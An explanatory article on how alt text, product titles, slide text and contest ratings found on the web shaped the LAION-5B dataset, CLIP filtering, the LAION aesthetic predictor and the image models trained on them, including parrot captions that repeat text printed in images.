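# How alt text, tags and captions written for other purposes shaped what generative models learned

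## How text from web pages became training data for image models

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion (released in 2022), generates a picture from a written prompt. To learn which words go with which pictures, it needs an enormous number of pictures paired with text, and for years hardly anyone wrote that text for training. Developers took the pairs from the web, where people had attached text to images for other reasons, such as helping blind visitors follow a page or making a shop's products rank high in search results. Vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about pictures, learned from the same material. Speech and language models picked up similar artifacts from subtitles and web pages.

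A metadata convention is a regular way of writing the text attached to a file or page, which people follow for a purpose unrelated to training models. For example, shops put size and colour in product names, photo agencies list keywords, and subtitlers sign their work. A model trained on millions of examples of a convention may reproduce it. Researchers can investigate case by case which conventions left a trace, how good the evidence is for each, and whether models also learned anything that deserves to be called a value. For image models, most of the training text came from the HTML alt attribute.

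### The alt attribute

HTML places a picture on a web page with an image tag, which can hold a line of text in an attribute named alt, short for "alternative". The 1995 specification of HTML 2.0 already included the attribute, as text for the browser to use in place of the picture. It then helped people with text-only browsers or slow connections as much as anyone. Blind users came to depend on it most, because a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, often has no other information about the picture. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, asked for text alternatives in its first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 1999, and they are still the first criterion in the current version.

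That criterion requires text that serves the same purpose as the image, which may differ from a description of how the image looks. For a magnifying-glass icon that starts a search, the right alt text is "Search" rather than "magnifying glass". So even an author who follows the guidance will sometimes write words that a stranger looking at the picture would not think of.

Purely decorative images, such as a flourish between two paragraphs, should get an empty alt attribute, written alt="", so that screen readers skip them. If the attribute is missing, many screen readers announce the image's file name, as the accessibility site a11ybot explains.

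### Descriptions and captions

Sighted readers rarely see alt text, but they do see the line printed under a picture. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Concadia*, use "description" for text that replaces an image and "caption" for text that adds to an image the reader can already see. In their example, a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas has the alt text "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas". The caption identifies Cavendish bananas as the main variety on the world market, but doesn't give enough visual detail to recreate the photograph.

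Concadia is a dataset of 96,918 Wikipedia images that each have a description and a caption, so the two can be compared for the same picture. Descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, and often include pairs like "white shirt" and "baseball cap". Captions contain more proper nouns ("San Francisco", "Tour de France"), and although they are slightly shorter, their vocabulary is about 50% larger. A picture's caption and description resemble each other more than randomly paired texts do, so captions carry some information about what the picture shows. From a sample of 10,000 articles, Kreiss and colleagues estimate that 91% of Wikipedia's images have a caption and only 6% have alt text, some of which consists of the words "alt text".

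Machine-learning researchers mostly ignore this distinction. They call any text that a training set pairs with an image a caption, and in sets scraped from the web that text is usually alt text. Alt text is meant to describe the image, and some authors use it that way, but others paste in a product title or the text from under the photograph, or leave whatever their software put there.

### How much alt text the web has

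WebAIM, an accessibility group in Utah, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every February. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that 53.1% of home pages in the 2026 scan had at least one image without alternative text, down from 55.5% in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025). In 2025, 18.5% of all images lacked alternative text. This share is lower than the share of pages because a page is counted even if only one of its images lacks the text.

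Some alternative text is useless. *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* (Wissiak) reports that 10.8% of images with alternative text in 2026 had something questionable or repetitive, such as "image", "blank", a file name, or a copy of the words next to the picture. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that alternative text was missing or poor for more than one in four images on home pages, which now have 66.6 images on average.

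HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) draws on a crawl of 17 million sites that included inner pages as well as home pages. In that crawl, 13 to 14% of images had no alt attribute and another 30% had an empty one, so somewhat more than half had any alt text. About a fifth of images had alt text of ten characters or fewer, and only about 1% had a hundred characters or more. About 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because authoring software had copied the file name into the field.

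These figures probably understate how often alt text fails to describe its image. An automated checker can flag "image" or a file name, but it will pass a string of search keywords or a sentence about a different photograph. The surveys are also more recent than the web pages behind the best-known image datasets, most of which use crawls from 2021 and earlier. This gap matters less than it might, because WebAIM found that the share of pages with missing alternative text fell between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed about the same.

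### Cleaning the text, then giving up on cleaning it

Google researchers tried early on to bring this material closer to plain description. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) extracted captions from billions of web pages and filtered them. The paper's full title describes the result as "cleaned" and "hypernymed" alt text. A hypernym is a more general word, such as "actor" for a particular actor's name. Replacing names this way would turn an invented caption such as "Meryl Streep arrives at the Dolby Theatre" into something like "actor arrives at a theatre".

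The counts from Wikipedia suggest why replacing names with general terms seemed worthwhile. People use many names in the text they write next to pictures, and a captioning model can hardly learn a name from one or two photographs, while it gets thousands of examples of a general term. But the model then learns to write "actor" where almost anyone would name the person, so the cleaning replaced the writers' convention with one the researchers had chosen.

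Cleaning also took a lot of work. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning*, the 2021 paper on Google's ALIGN model, criticized such datasets for needing heavy annotation, parsing and balancing, and said they had not grown beyond about ten million examples. Google instead trained ALIGN on more than a billion noisy pairs of images and alt text. *Vision-Language Pre-training* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates the turn to noisy web data to ALIGN and CLIP, an OpenAI model also published in 2021. By the time of that survey, the largest training sets had passed twelve billion pairs.

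When Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021), they considered using YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr. Many of its "titles" were file names like 20160716_113957.JPG, and some "descriptions" were camera exposure settings. Keeping only images with English text in natural language would have left 15 million. So they gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the wider internet, choosing pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search terms. They took at most 20,000 pairs per term to keep common subjects from dominating. The core of the term list was every word that occurs at least a hundred times in the English Wikipedia.

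### From page to training pair

Open datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages. A script finds the image tags that have text in the alt attribute and records each image's address and text. Another program then downloads the images. The script skips images with an empty alt attribute, which page authors use to mark decorative images so that screen readers ignore them. This also kept many borders and spacers out of the training data.

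Crawling can also separate an image from the rest of its page. Kreiss and colleagues observe that people who write alt text generally know the context in which the image appears, but crawled datasets often don't preserve it. "Our founder" is clear under a company's name, but in a list of a billion image-text pairs it could mean the founder of any company.

Much of the remaining text is junk, and a billion lines are too many for people to read. LAION, a German non-profit that built the largest open image-text datasets, used CLIP to filter them. CLIP turns any image and any text into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length and compares them by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between an image and its own text is the pair's CLIP score. Dataset builders pick a threshold, discard every pair that scores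 below it, and train on the rest.

CLIP, the model used as the filter, learned to match images with text from web text much like the text it filters. If a certain style of product title regularly accompanied product photos in CLIP's training data, CLIP should give that style a decent score when it appears in a new crawl.

### What the two training objectives reward

Radford and colleagues first had a model predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, and they put this down to the wide variety of descriptions, comments and other text that accompanies images. They switched to an easier task, in which the model receives a batch of N images and N texts and has to work out which text belongs to which image. Let s<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine similarity between image i and text j, and let τ be a "temperature" that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss,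 the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text i, out of all the images. The loss shrinks as both approach 1. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones. The formula doesn't measure whether the text describes the image. Any feature of the text can help lower the loss if it correlates with something visible and distinguishes this pair from the others. That feature could be the name of the object in the picture, but it could equally be a brand name or the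 house style of one website. The method is still standard, and Vo's textbook on vision-language models, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), treats contrastive pretraining as one of the key developments in the field.

Stable Diffusion and its relatives learn by removing noise. During training a program adds random noise ε to an image x, in an amount that depends on a step number t. The model receives the noisy image x<sub>t</sub>, the step number and the caption c, and has to guess what noise the program added:

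$$L_{\text{denoising}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the model's prediction ε<sub>θ</sub>, averaged over captioned images, random noise and steps. When the picture is almost all noise, the caption is the best clue to the original image, so the model learns which kinds of images tend to come with which kinds of text.

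To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts, using the user's prompt in place of the training caption. The model processes the prompt exactly as it processed alt text, so a web author's habits in writing alt text can affect the images a user gets years later. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder also converted the prompt into vectors, so CLIP influenced both which image-text pairs the model trained on and how it represented the words.

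### Three pairs and a filter

Suppose a crawl finds the three images below. The scores are invented but within the range CLIP usually gives. The threshold is 0.28, which LAION set for English text in the LAION-5B dataset.

| Image | Alt text | CLIP score | Outcome | What training can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of boots on a white background | "Mens Waterproof Hiking Boots Brown UK 10 Free Delivery" | 0.31 | Kept | Boots, brown, and the look of a shop photo |
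| Black dog asleep on a red sofa | "A black dog asleep on a red sofa" | 0.34 | Kept | Objects, colours, a posture |
| Children at a birthday party | "IMG_4471.jpg" | 0.16 | Dropped | Nothing |

The sentence about the dog teaches the model what a developer would hope. In the product title, "boots" and "brown" describe the picture, but "free delivery" does not. Over many such pairs, the model learns to associate that phrase with whatever the pictures share, most likely a single object on a plain white background.

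How much a contrastive model learns from the boots photo depends on the other texts in the batch. If the photo scores 0.12 with the sentence about the dog, and τ is 0.07, its value at the start of CLIP's training, the model gives the right title a probability of 0.94, which leaves little to learn. Adding another text, "Womens Waterproof Hiking Boots Brown UK 6 Free Delivery", which scores 0.29 with the same photo, lowers that probability to 0.55. To raise it again, the model has to find something in the picture that goes with "Mens" and "UK 10" but not with "Womens" and "UK 6". A shop sorts its stock by sex and size so that customers can find their boots, and the loss trains the model to tell those categories apart visually.

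The filter removes the party photo because its text is a file name beginning with "IMG_", even though the picture of children at a party is a good one. Had the photo been kept, a model might have learned to associate "IMG_" with amateur snapshots. A file name made of ordinary words, such as "black-dog-sofa.jpg", would probably pass, since CLIP can use those words. The filter might well reject "Search" as the alt text for a magnifying-glass icon, although accessibility guidelines ask for exactly that. A CLIP score measures how well the words fit the picture, by the standards of the web text CLIP learned from, and does not measure why someone wrote them.

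### Three grades of evidence

A model's output may resemble a habit of web authors because of that habit or for some other reason. A hypothetical example is a text-to-image model that puts boots on a white background whenever the prompt contains "free delivery".

The weakest evidence for a link between a caption phrase and a model's output is co-occurrence in the training data. For example, a search may find that a phrase describing boots often appears with white backgrounds. This shows that the model could have learned the association there. It doesn't rule out that the model would show any boots on a white background, since shops took most photographs of boots, whatever the captions said.

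Comparing matched subsets gives stronger evidence. The researcher selects groups of examples that are alike in every measurable respect except the convention, such as boots from similar shops with and without the phrase, and checks whether the model's behaviour differs between the groups. If it does, the abundance of shop photos cannot be the whole explanation, but an unmeasured difference still could be. For instance, shops with free delivery might also use a different kind of photographer.

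Retraining on altered data is the strongest test. The researcher deletes "free delivery" from the captions, keeps everything else the same, trains the model again from the start, and checks whether the behaviour has gone. If it has, and repeated runs give the same result, the phrase was the cause. Few groups outside the large companies can afford to do this with billions of pairs, so the rest tend to use smaller models, and an effect found in a small model may weaken or vanish in a large one. Retraining also requires the data. OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights but not its 400 million training pairs, so outsiders who want to explain CLIP's behaviour have to search a substitute, such as LAION's datasets, and assume that the two are alike.

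## LAION-5B: product titles, slide text and contest ratings

Researchers who need a substitute for CLIP's training data often turn to LAION-5B, which LAION released in March 2022. It consists of 5.85 billion links to images, each with its alt text. About 2.3 billion of the texts are in English and slightly fewer are in other languages. Language-detection software couldn't identify the language of the remaining 1.3 billion.

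Viewing every image in LAION-5B for one second each, forty hours a week, would take 781 years, according to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*. This investigation was published in March 2024 by Knowing Machines, a research project on how people train machine-learning systems. *Models All The Way Down* reports counts of which websites the images came from and what CLIP scores the image-text pairs had. It also proposes explanations for these findings, some of which are less certain than the counts.

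### Pinterest, Shopify and SlidePlayer

Nearly 155 million of LAION-5B's image-text pairs, about one in forty, came from Pinterest, where users save pictures they like. Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 140 million, and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations, supplied 72 million. Together the three sites account for about 6% of the dataset. Beaumont (2022) wrote in *LAION-5B*, the post that announced the dataset, that it covers millions of domains. But *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 domains supplied about 36% of a subset of 1.2 billion English pairs. Most of the 25 were shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts.

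A site gets a large share of the dataset if it hosts many pictures, gives most of them alt text, and has alt text that CLIP scores highly. Buschek and Thorp give a different explanation for each site's alt text. Pinterest generates the captions on its pages from alt text, so users learned to write it before they pinned a picture. Shopify's sellers write alt text for search engine optimisation (SEO), choosing words to make search engines rank their pages higher. SlidePlayer "seems to add" alt text automatically by copying the words on each slide.

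The explanation for SlidePlayer is the easiest to believe, because anyone can compare the alt text with the slide, and people are unlikely to have typed out 72 million slides by hand. CLIP also tends to give high scores to pictures of text when the alt text repeats it, which would help slides pass LAION's filter. The motives of Pinterest users and Shopify sellers are harder to establish, because a caption doesn't show why someone wrote it, and Buschek and Thorp report no survey of the writers.

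LAION's files list the address of each image but not of the page that displayed it, so a count by domain shows where the images were stored. If a blogger displays a picture stored on Pinterest, the image-text pair counts under Pinterest even though the blogger wrote the alt text.

### What Google asked for

For sellers, at least, the incentive to write for search engines is well documented. In December, *Using ALT attributes smartly* (MacNamara, 2007), a post on Google's blog for website owners, introduced a video of tips on making pictures easier to find. An update to the post explained that Google concentrated on the alt attribute because Googlebot, the program that collects pages for its index, "does not see the images directly". The advice was much the same eleven years later, when John Mueller of Google called alt text "extremely helpful" for anyone who wants images to rank (quoted in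 Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2018).

In its current guide to image search, Google still treats alt text as the most important attribute for describing an image, although it now combines the text with computer vision and the contents of the page. Google asks for "useful, information-rich content that uses keywords appropriately" and rates sample alt texts for a photograph of a puppy. It rates "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" as best and plain "puppy" as acceptable. It rates missing alt text as bad, along with a 28-word string that lists several breeds and ends with "cheap dogfood puppy food".

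The long string is an example of keyword stuffing, which Google's spam policies define as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate rankings. Image search relied on words without examining the picture, so each extra word was another search that the page might match. Someone with a photograph of a Dalmatian could add "labrador" and "dog food" to try to attract people searching for those. Google warns that sites that do this may rank lower or disappear from its results.

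That penalty doesn't keep the text out of a training set. LAION didn't filter pages by search ranking, as Metaphysic, a company that makes AI-generated video, pointed out in an article on SEO and training data. Its example from LAION is concept art for the video game *Far Cry 4*, with a caption that starts accurately and then adds a string of furniture retail terms.

Metaphysic also suggests that stuffed captions may do better than others in filtering because their length makes them look like careful descriptions. It gives no measurements, and the filters LAION describes don't obviously favor long captions. They removed texts of fewer than five characters, but extra length beyond that gave no direct advantage. Mentioning furniture in the caption of a mountain picture might well lower its CLIP score.

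Beaumont's figures on caption length put a rough upper limit on how common the most extreme keyword stuffing can be. Half of the English captions are about 54 characters or shorter, and 95% are 152 or shorter. Google's example of keyword stuffing has about 180 characters, so at most one English caption in twenty is that long, and many of those are presumably ordinary sentences. Shorter lists of keywords could still be common.

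Shopify gives its sellers similar advice. It tells them to take keywords from the page where the image appears, and to describe what the image shows, "not what you want someone to think about the image". Shopify's *Adding alt text to media* mentions customers with visual impairments and adds that alt text can boost a website's SEO. It recommends 125 characters or fewer. Sellers can also upload alt text for many products at once from a spreadsheet. This advice supports Buschek and Thorp's account of why sellers write alt text, but it doesn't show how many sellers followed it or how many left the alt text to their shop's software.

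### Does the dataset show how search engines see the world?

Buschek and Thorp conclude from this that LAION-5B contains less about how humans see the world than about "how search engines see the world", and that commercial logic has powerfully shaped it.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) prints twelve captions from randomly shuffled data, four from each of three language groups, with unsafe images left out. About half appear to be titles of things for sale, including a wheel grinder with its part numbers, a spiral notebook with beach umbrellas on the cover and a pair of Fila running shoes. Two are news headlines, and one looks like a list of stock-photo keywords in Polish. None is an ordinary sentence describing the picture. Twelve captions are too few to estimate a percentage, but the paper also reports on a larger random sample of the pairs with no detected language.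 Those pairs often show products or places, and their captions may include SEO keywords or product tags.

The first half of the claim is weaker. LAION-5B contains text by people who were guessing what Google's ranking system would reward, and text by people who weren't thinking about it, but no direct record of the ranking system itself. Of the three large sites, Buschek and Thorp mention search ranking only for Shopify, which supplied 2.4% of the pairs. They say that alt text "most often" describes what site owners want algorithms to see, but they don't report sorting any captions by purpose.

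Their own example shows how hard such sorting would be. The alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" is laid out like a web page's title, with the product first and the shop's name after it. The seller may have chosen it for Google, or written it for shoppers and let the software copy it into the alt attribute. Either way, "heart shaped sunnies" is a fair description of the sunglasses.

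Text written for search can still describe a picture well. "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" would work for Google, a blind reader and the developer of an image model. Even a list of keywords can be good training material if the words fit the picture. Schuhmann and colleagues point to BASIC, a Google model that classified images very well after its developers had turned 5 billion of its 6.6 billion captions into lists of categories. The harm comes from words unrelated to the image, and nobody has published a count of those in LAION-5B.

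The evidence suggests that much of LAION-5B's text comes from people who had something to sell or publish and wanted strangers to find it. Buschek and Thorp examined the training data but didn't run experiments on a model, so for these sites the evidence shows only which text and images occur together, not how the text affected image models.

### The threshold

LAION's CLIP threshold was 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others. Together with the other filters, these thresholds removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

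Buschek and Thorp counted 937,489,831 pairs, 16% of the dataset, with scores within 0.01 of the relevant threshold. LAION would have excluded all of them if it had set both thresholds 0.01 higher. Lowering both by 0.01 would probably have added at least as many pairs, since scores are concentrated near the bottom of the range and tens of billions of candidates fell below it. Only 22,645 pairs score above 0.5.

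A difference of 0.01 is small compared with the errors in CLIP's scores. LAION used one of the smaller CLIP models because OpenAI hadn't yet released the larger ones when the work began. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that this model may have kept pairs whose text has little to do with the image and discarded some good ones. With a different CLIP model, many pairs near the cutoff would have fallen on the other side of it.

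Accounts differ on how LAION chose the thresholds. According to Buschek and Thorp, the developers trained a model on samples from Common Crawl and compared it with standard benchmarks. Beaumont, who helped build the dataset, writes that LAION selected the thresholds "based on human inspection of the test results". Beaumont's account is first-hand and probably more reliable, though people may have inspected results of the kind that Buschek and Thorp describe.

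The CLIP score depends on the contents of the images, so a photograph of a dog with the alt text "boots" will usually fail. Buschek and Thorp therefore go too far when they write that those contents play "no role at all" in the selection. They do show that no person judged the individual pairs and that a tiny change to the threshold adds or removes hundreds of millions of them, but they don't show which kinds of text lie near the threshold. If product titles are as common there as elsewhere, a stricter threshold would have produced a smaller dataset with much the same character.

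Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) highlights a different point from the investigation, that builders of large datasets rely on models that themselves learned from automatically selected data. One such model, the language detector, labelled more than 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Buschek and Thorp looked at some of these captions and found that most were in English or another language. Such errors affected image models because LAION drew its best-known selection for image generation only from captions that the detector had labelled as English. Product titles made up of brand names and codes often didn't get that label. One caption with no detected language begins with a string of digits and letters and continues "Fila Omnispeed Men Us 10 Multi Color Running Shoe".

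### A model of what people like

A text-to-image model trained on everything in LAION-5B would spend much of its time on dull product shots and blurry thumbnails. LAION therefore built a program to estimate how much people would like each picture, and published subsets of the images with the highest estimates. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the method. CLIP first turns the image x into a vector v(x) of 768 numbers. The predictor then calculates a weighted sum:

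$$\hat{r}(x) = w \cdot v(x) + b$$

Here w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. LAION adjusted both until the predicted rating r̂ came close to the ratings, from 1 to 10, that people had given several hundred thousand images. The caption doesn't appear in the formula, so the predicted rating depends only on the picture.

The ratings came from three collections. Taylor and colleagues went through each collection's files and reconstructed its history from blog posts, code and a video they found through an old message on Discord, a chat service.

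| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA: photographs from dpchallenge.com | 255,530 | Members of the contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions: AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts on Discord | 1 |
| LAION-Logos: images from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1 |

The ratings from dpchallenge.com, like much of the alt text in LAION-5B, were originally made for another purpose. The site runs photography contests on set themes, and its members vote to decide who wins. In 2012, computer-vision researchers copied the photographs and votes, without asking the members, to study how to sort pictures by appeal. They warned that a vote measures how good a photograph is for its theme, and that photographs for themes such as fear tend to get lower marks. LAION's predictor uses the average vote and ignores the theme, so it could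 learn that gloomy pictures are bad, even though voters had marked them down only as entries for a gloomy theme.

Buschek and Thorp stress how few people's tastes went into the predictor, citing a "handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. The Discord ratings support this well. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of them, and the collection's documentation warns that their preferences dominate it. The contest ratings came from a larger group. The contest site's 50 most active reviewers have written more than 7.5 million reviews, but even if all of these were in AVA, they would make up only about 14% of its roughly 54 million votes. The contest voters were not varied, however, since 95% of the 41 top reviewers who give a location are in the United States, Canada or Europe.

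Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, had more influence than any of the raters because he decided which predictor to use. He tried several more complicated predictors, and some matched the ratings more closely, but he chose the simple version because it produced the most appealing results "in our subjective view" when LAION used it to rank the images in LAION-5B.

### The subsets and the models that used them

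LAION applied the predictor to the 2.37 billion images with English captions and published six overlapping subsets.

| Minimum predicted score | Pairs | Share of the English captions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Buschek and Thorp call the subset of 600 million the smallest, but three of the others are much smaller. They also say, without giving a source, that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, fine-tuned its model on that subset. Schuhmann's post doesn't mention Midjourney. It names the first version of Stable Diffusion as the model trained on the subset, and Schuhmann and colleagues' paper confirms that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's aesthetic data, along with the full English set and a selection of high-resolution images.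 Buschek and Thorp also mistakenly describe LAION's 176,000 Discord examples as the top-scoring images. Schuhmann describes them as pairs of an image and a rating, and Taylor and colleagues' figures support this, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings. The difference matters because a predictor trained only on top-scoring images would have no examples of what people dislike.

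The scores are meaningful only within a particular version of the predictor. LAION had built an earlier version from only 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. LAION's page on the resulting subsets reports 120 million images scoring above 7, whereas the later predictor scored only 625,000 images at 6.5 or higher.

### Audits of the predictor

Taylor and colleagues compared the images that score at least 6.5, a cut-off that researchers often use for high quality, with the rest. The top 25 domains supply about 52% of the high-scoring pairs instead of 36%, and twelve of those domains are new to the list. Most are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their own work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. Selecting images by score therefore changed the mix of captions as well as the look of the pictures, although the predictor does not use captions. A picture from DeviantArt is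 more likely to come with a title and an artist's name than with product details such as a shoe size.

Captions that mention women also appear above the cut-off more often than chance would predict, while those that mention men or LGBTQ people appear less often. Taylor and colleagues connect this with a male gaze in Western art. An audit of captions can't show whether the predictor favours pictures of women or the kinds of photograph, such as studio portraits, whose captions often mention women.

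They then ran the predictor on two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian departments. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western painting, the predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, and to one of 762 works by Picasso.

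Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in the museum results, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes. The raters' backgrounds make that plausible, but the results also have a simpler partial explanation, which the researchers acknowledge. The predictor gives flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of objects. None of the museum's 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings of similar subjects and styles from different traditions.

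The audit suggests that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. That fits Cortès and Picasso but not the woodblock prints or Impressionist paintings, which also scored well. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a recent image generator, describes a different bias. The generator's developers tried the predictor on a small, varied set of images and found that it rated anime and casual snapshots too highly. On their benchmark, it agreed poorly with human ratings. They blame the AI-generated images in the predictor's training data, though these make up only about a third of the total. "Pleasant, recognisable scenes" may be the best short description of what the predictor favours.

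Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, examined whether the predictor gives higher scores to lighter or darker skin. Xu made six altered copies of each of 210 photographs of real faces, changing only the lightness of the skin. On average, making the skin either darker or lighter lowered the score. Making the same change to the rest of the picture instead lowered it by a similar amount, which suggests that the editing itself caused the drop. On 54 AI-generated faces, however, the predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On the real photographs it scored lighter skin slightly higher, with an effect less than a sixth as strong.

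LAION-5B consists of images from the web, most of them older than modern image generators, so the result for photographs is more relevant here. That result makes it unlikely that a simple preference for one skin tone explains what the filter let through. Xu notes that changing the lightness of skin doesn't change hair or facial features, so the experiment can't show whether the predictor treats racial groups differently.

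These audits show that the aesthetic predictor favors certain kinds of images and that filtering with it changed the training set. Stable Diffusion was trained on the selected images, so its pictures probably reflect that bias, but the size of the effect is unknown. None of the audits compares an image model trained with the filter to one trained without it.

### Withdrawal and successors

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline. Tech Policy Press' *LAION5B Stable Diffusion and the Original Sin of Generative AI* reports that within two weeks, several websites that had let artists and independent researchers search the dataset also removed their tools. There was good reason to remove them, but their removal made it harder for outsiders to check which captions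 a model had learned from.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links using lists of known illegal material from child-protection organisations. Since the cleaning targeted illegal images, the product titles and slide text stayed as they were.

Several people from LAION, working in a larger team, published another dataset, CommonPool, in April 2023, before LAION-5B went offline. Buschek and Thorp mistakenly describe it as a release by LAION's developers while LAION-5B was offline. CommonPool contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, each with a CLIP score. Its captions are also alt text, so they too reflect the habits of sellers and uploaders.

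The aesthetic predictor has also outlasted the dataset it was built for. Taylor and colleagues found that developers had used it to select images for companies' internal datasets and to grade the output of new models, and that LAION had released no replacement by January 2026. It is harder to tell which recent models learned from LAION's captions. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data.

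## Captions that repeat the words printed in the image

SlidePlayer's alt text copies the words on each slide, and similar copying happens all over the web when a picture contains writing. An online bookshop, for example, labels a cover with the title and author printed on it. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call such texts parrot captions in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. Their examples from LAION's data include "Nobody Knows But You by Anica Mrose Rissi" for a book and "Flute is my super power Tote Bag" for a bag with that slogan. Another, "how-to-make-bubbles-that-bounce", looks like a file name that repeats the headline in the image.

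Accessibility guidelines often call for copying the printed words, because people usually put words in a picture so that others will read them. One caption in the data, evidently written for people who can't see the image, starts with "Text reads:" and then transcribes a graphic for parents of young swimmers. The tote bag's seller probably copied the slogan for a more commercial reason, since it distinguishes this bag from the shop's others.

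A contrastive model like CLIP can use a word that appears in both the picture and the caption as a shortcut for matching them. If a bag has "flute" printed on it and the caption includes that word, a model that recognizes the printed word can pick the right caption out of the 32,768 in a training batch without learning what a bag looks like.

### How common parrot captions are

Lin and colleagues ran a text-spotting program on 1.985 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. For each pair they compared the set of words in the caption with the set of words that the program found in the image:

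$$\text{match rate} = \frac{|\,W_{\text{caption}} \cap W_{\text{image}}\,|}{|\,W_{\text{caption}}\,|}$$

The tote bag's caption has seven words, five of which are on the bag, so its match rate is 71%.

The program found text in 1.08 billion images, or 54.6%. Across the whole dataset, 15.4% of caption words exactly matched a word in the image, and 30.5% matched under a looser test that allowed for the program's spelling mistakes. Words in larger type appeared in captions more often than words in smaller type.

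In 664 million pairs, a third of the total, the caption shared at least one exact word with the text in the image. The paper's introduction puts this share at over 90%, which can't be right for the whole dataset, since only 54.6% of the images contain any text. The one-third figure also includes some accidental matches, because a single shared "the" counts.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for *T-MARS* when they sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what connected the image to its caption. In about 40% of the pairs, text in the image corresponded to the caption. In half of those, or 21% of all pairs, the text was the only connection, as with many book covers.

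### Painting out the words

Lin and colleagues tested how much printed words affect CLIP scores by erasing the words from images. They filled the text areas with colours from the surrounding pixels, then used OpenAI's CLIP to score each altered image against its original caption. Painting over any part of a picture might lower its score, so they also made control versions by painting over areas where a different image had its text.

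| Version of the image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for the shared words | 0.334 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |

Erasing the words shared with the caption lowered the mean score by 0.037, while the control lowered it by 0.002. Images with text normally score higher than images without it, but they score clearly lower once all their text is erased. Many of them apparently passed LAION's filter because of their words, even though their pictures match the captions less well than an ordinary photograph would.

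Suppose an image of a plain bag and its caption score 0.26, so the filter drops them for falling below LAION's cutoff of 0.28. A similar bag with a slogan that the caption repeats might gain 0.035 from the shared words and pass with 0.295. Such a filter raises the share of parrot captions in the dataset, so a model trained on it is trained more on reading text in images. The typical gain in the raw crawl is probably smaller than 0.035, though, because Lin and colleagues measured only pairs that had passed the filter, and pairs with an unusually large gain were the most likely to pass.

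The effect also varies between images. Removing the text raised some CLIP scores, because the words had nothing to do with the caption. A watermark or a name on a handbag can lower the score in this way.

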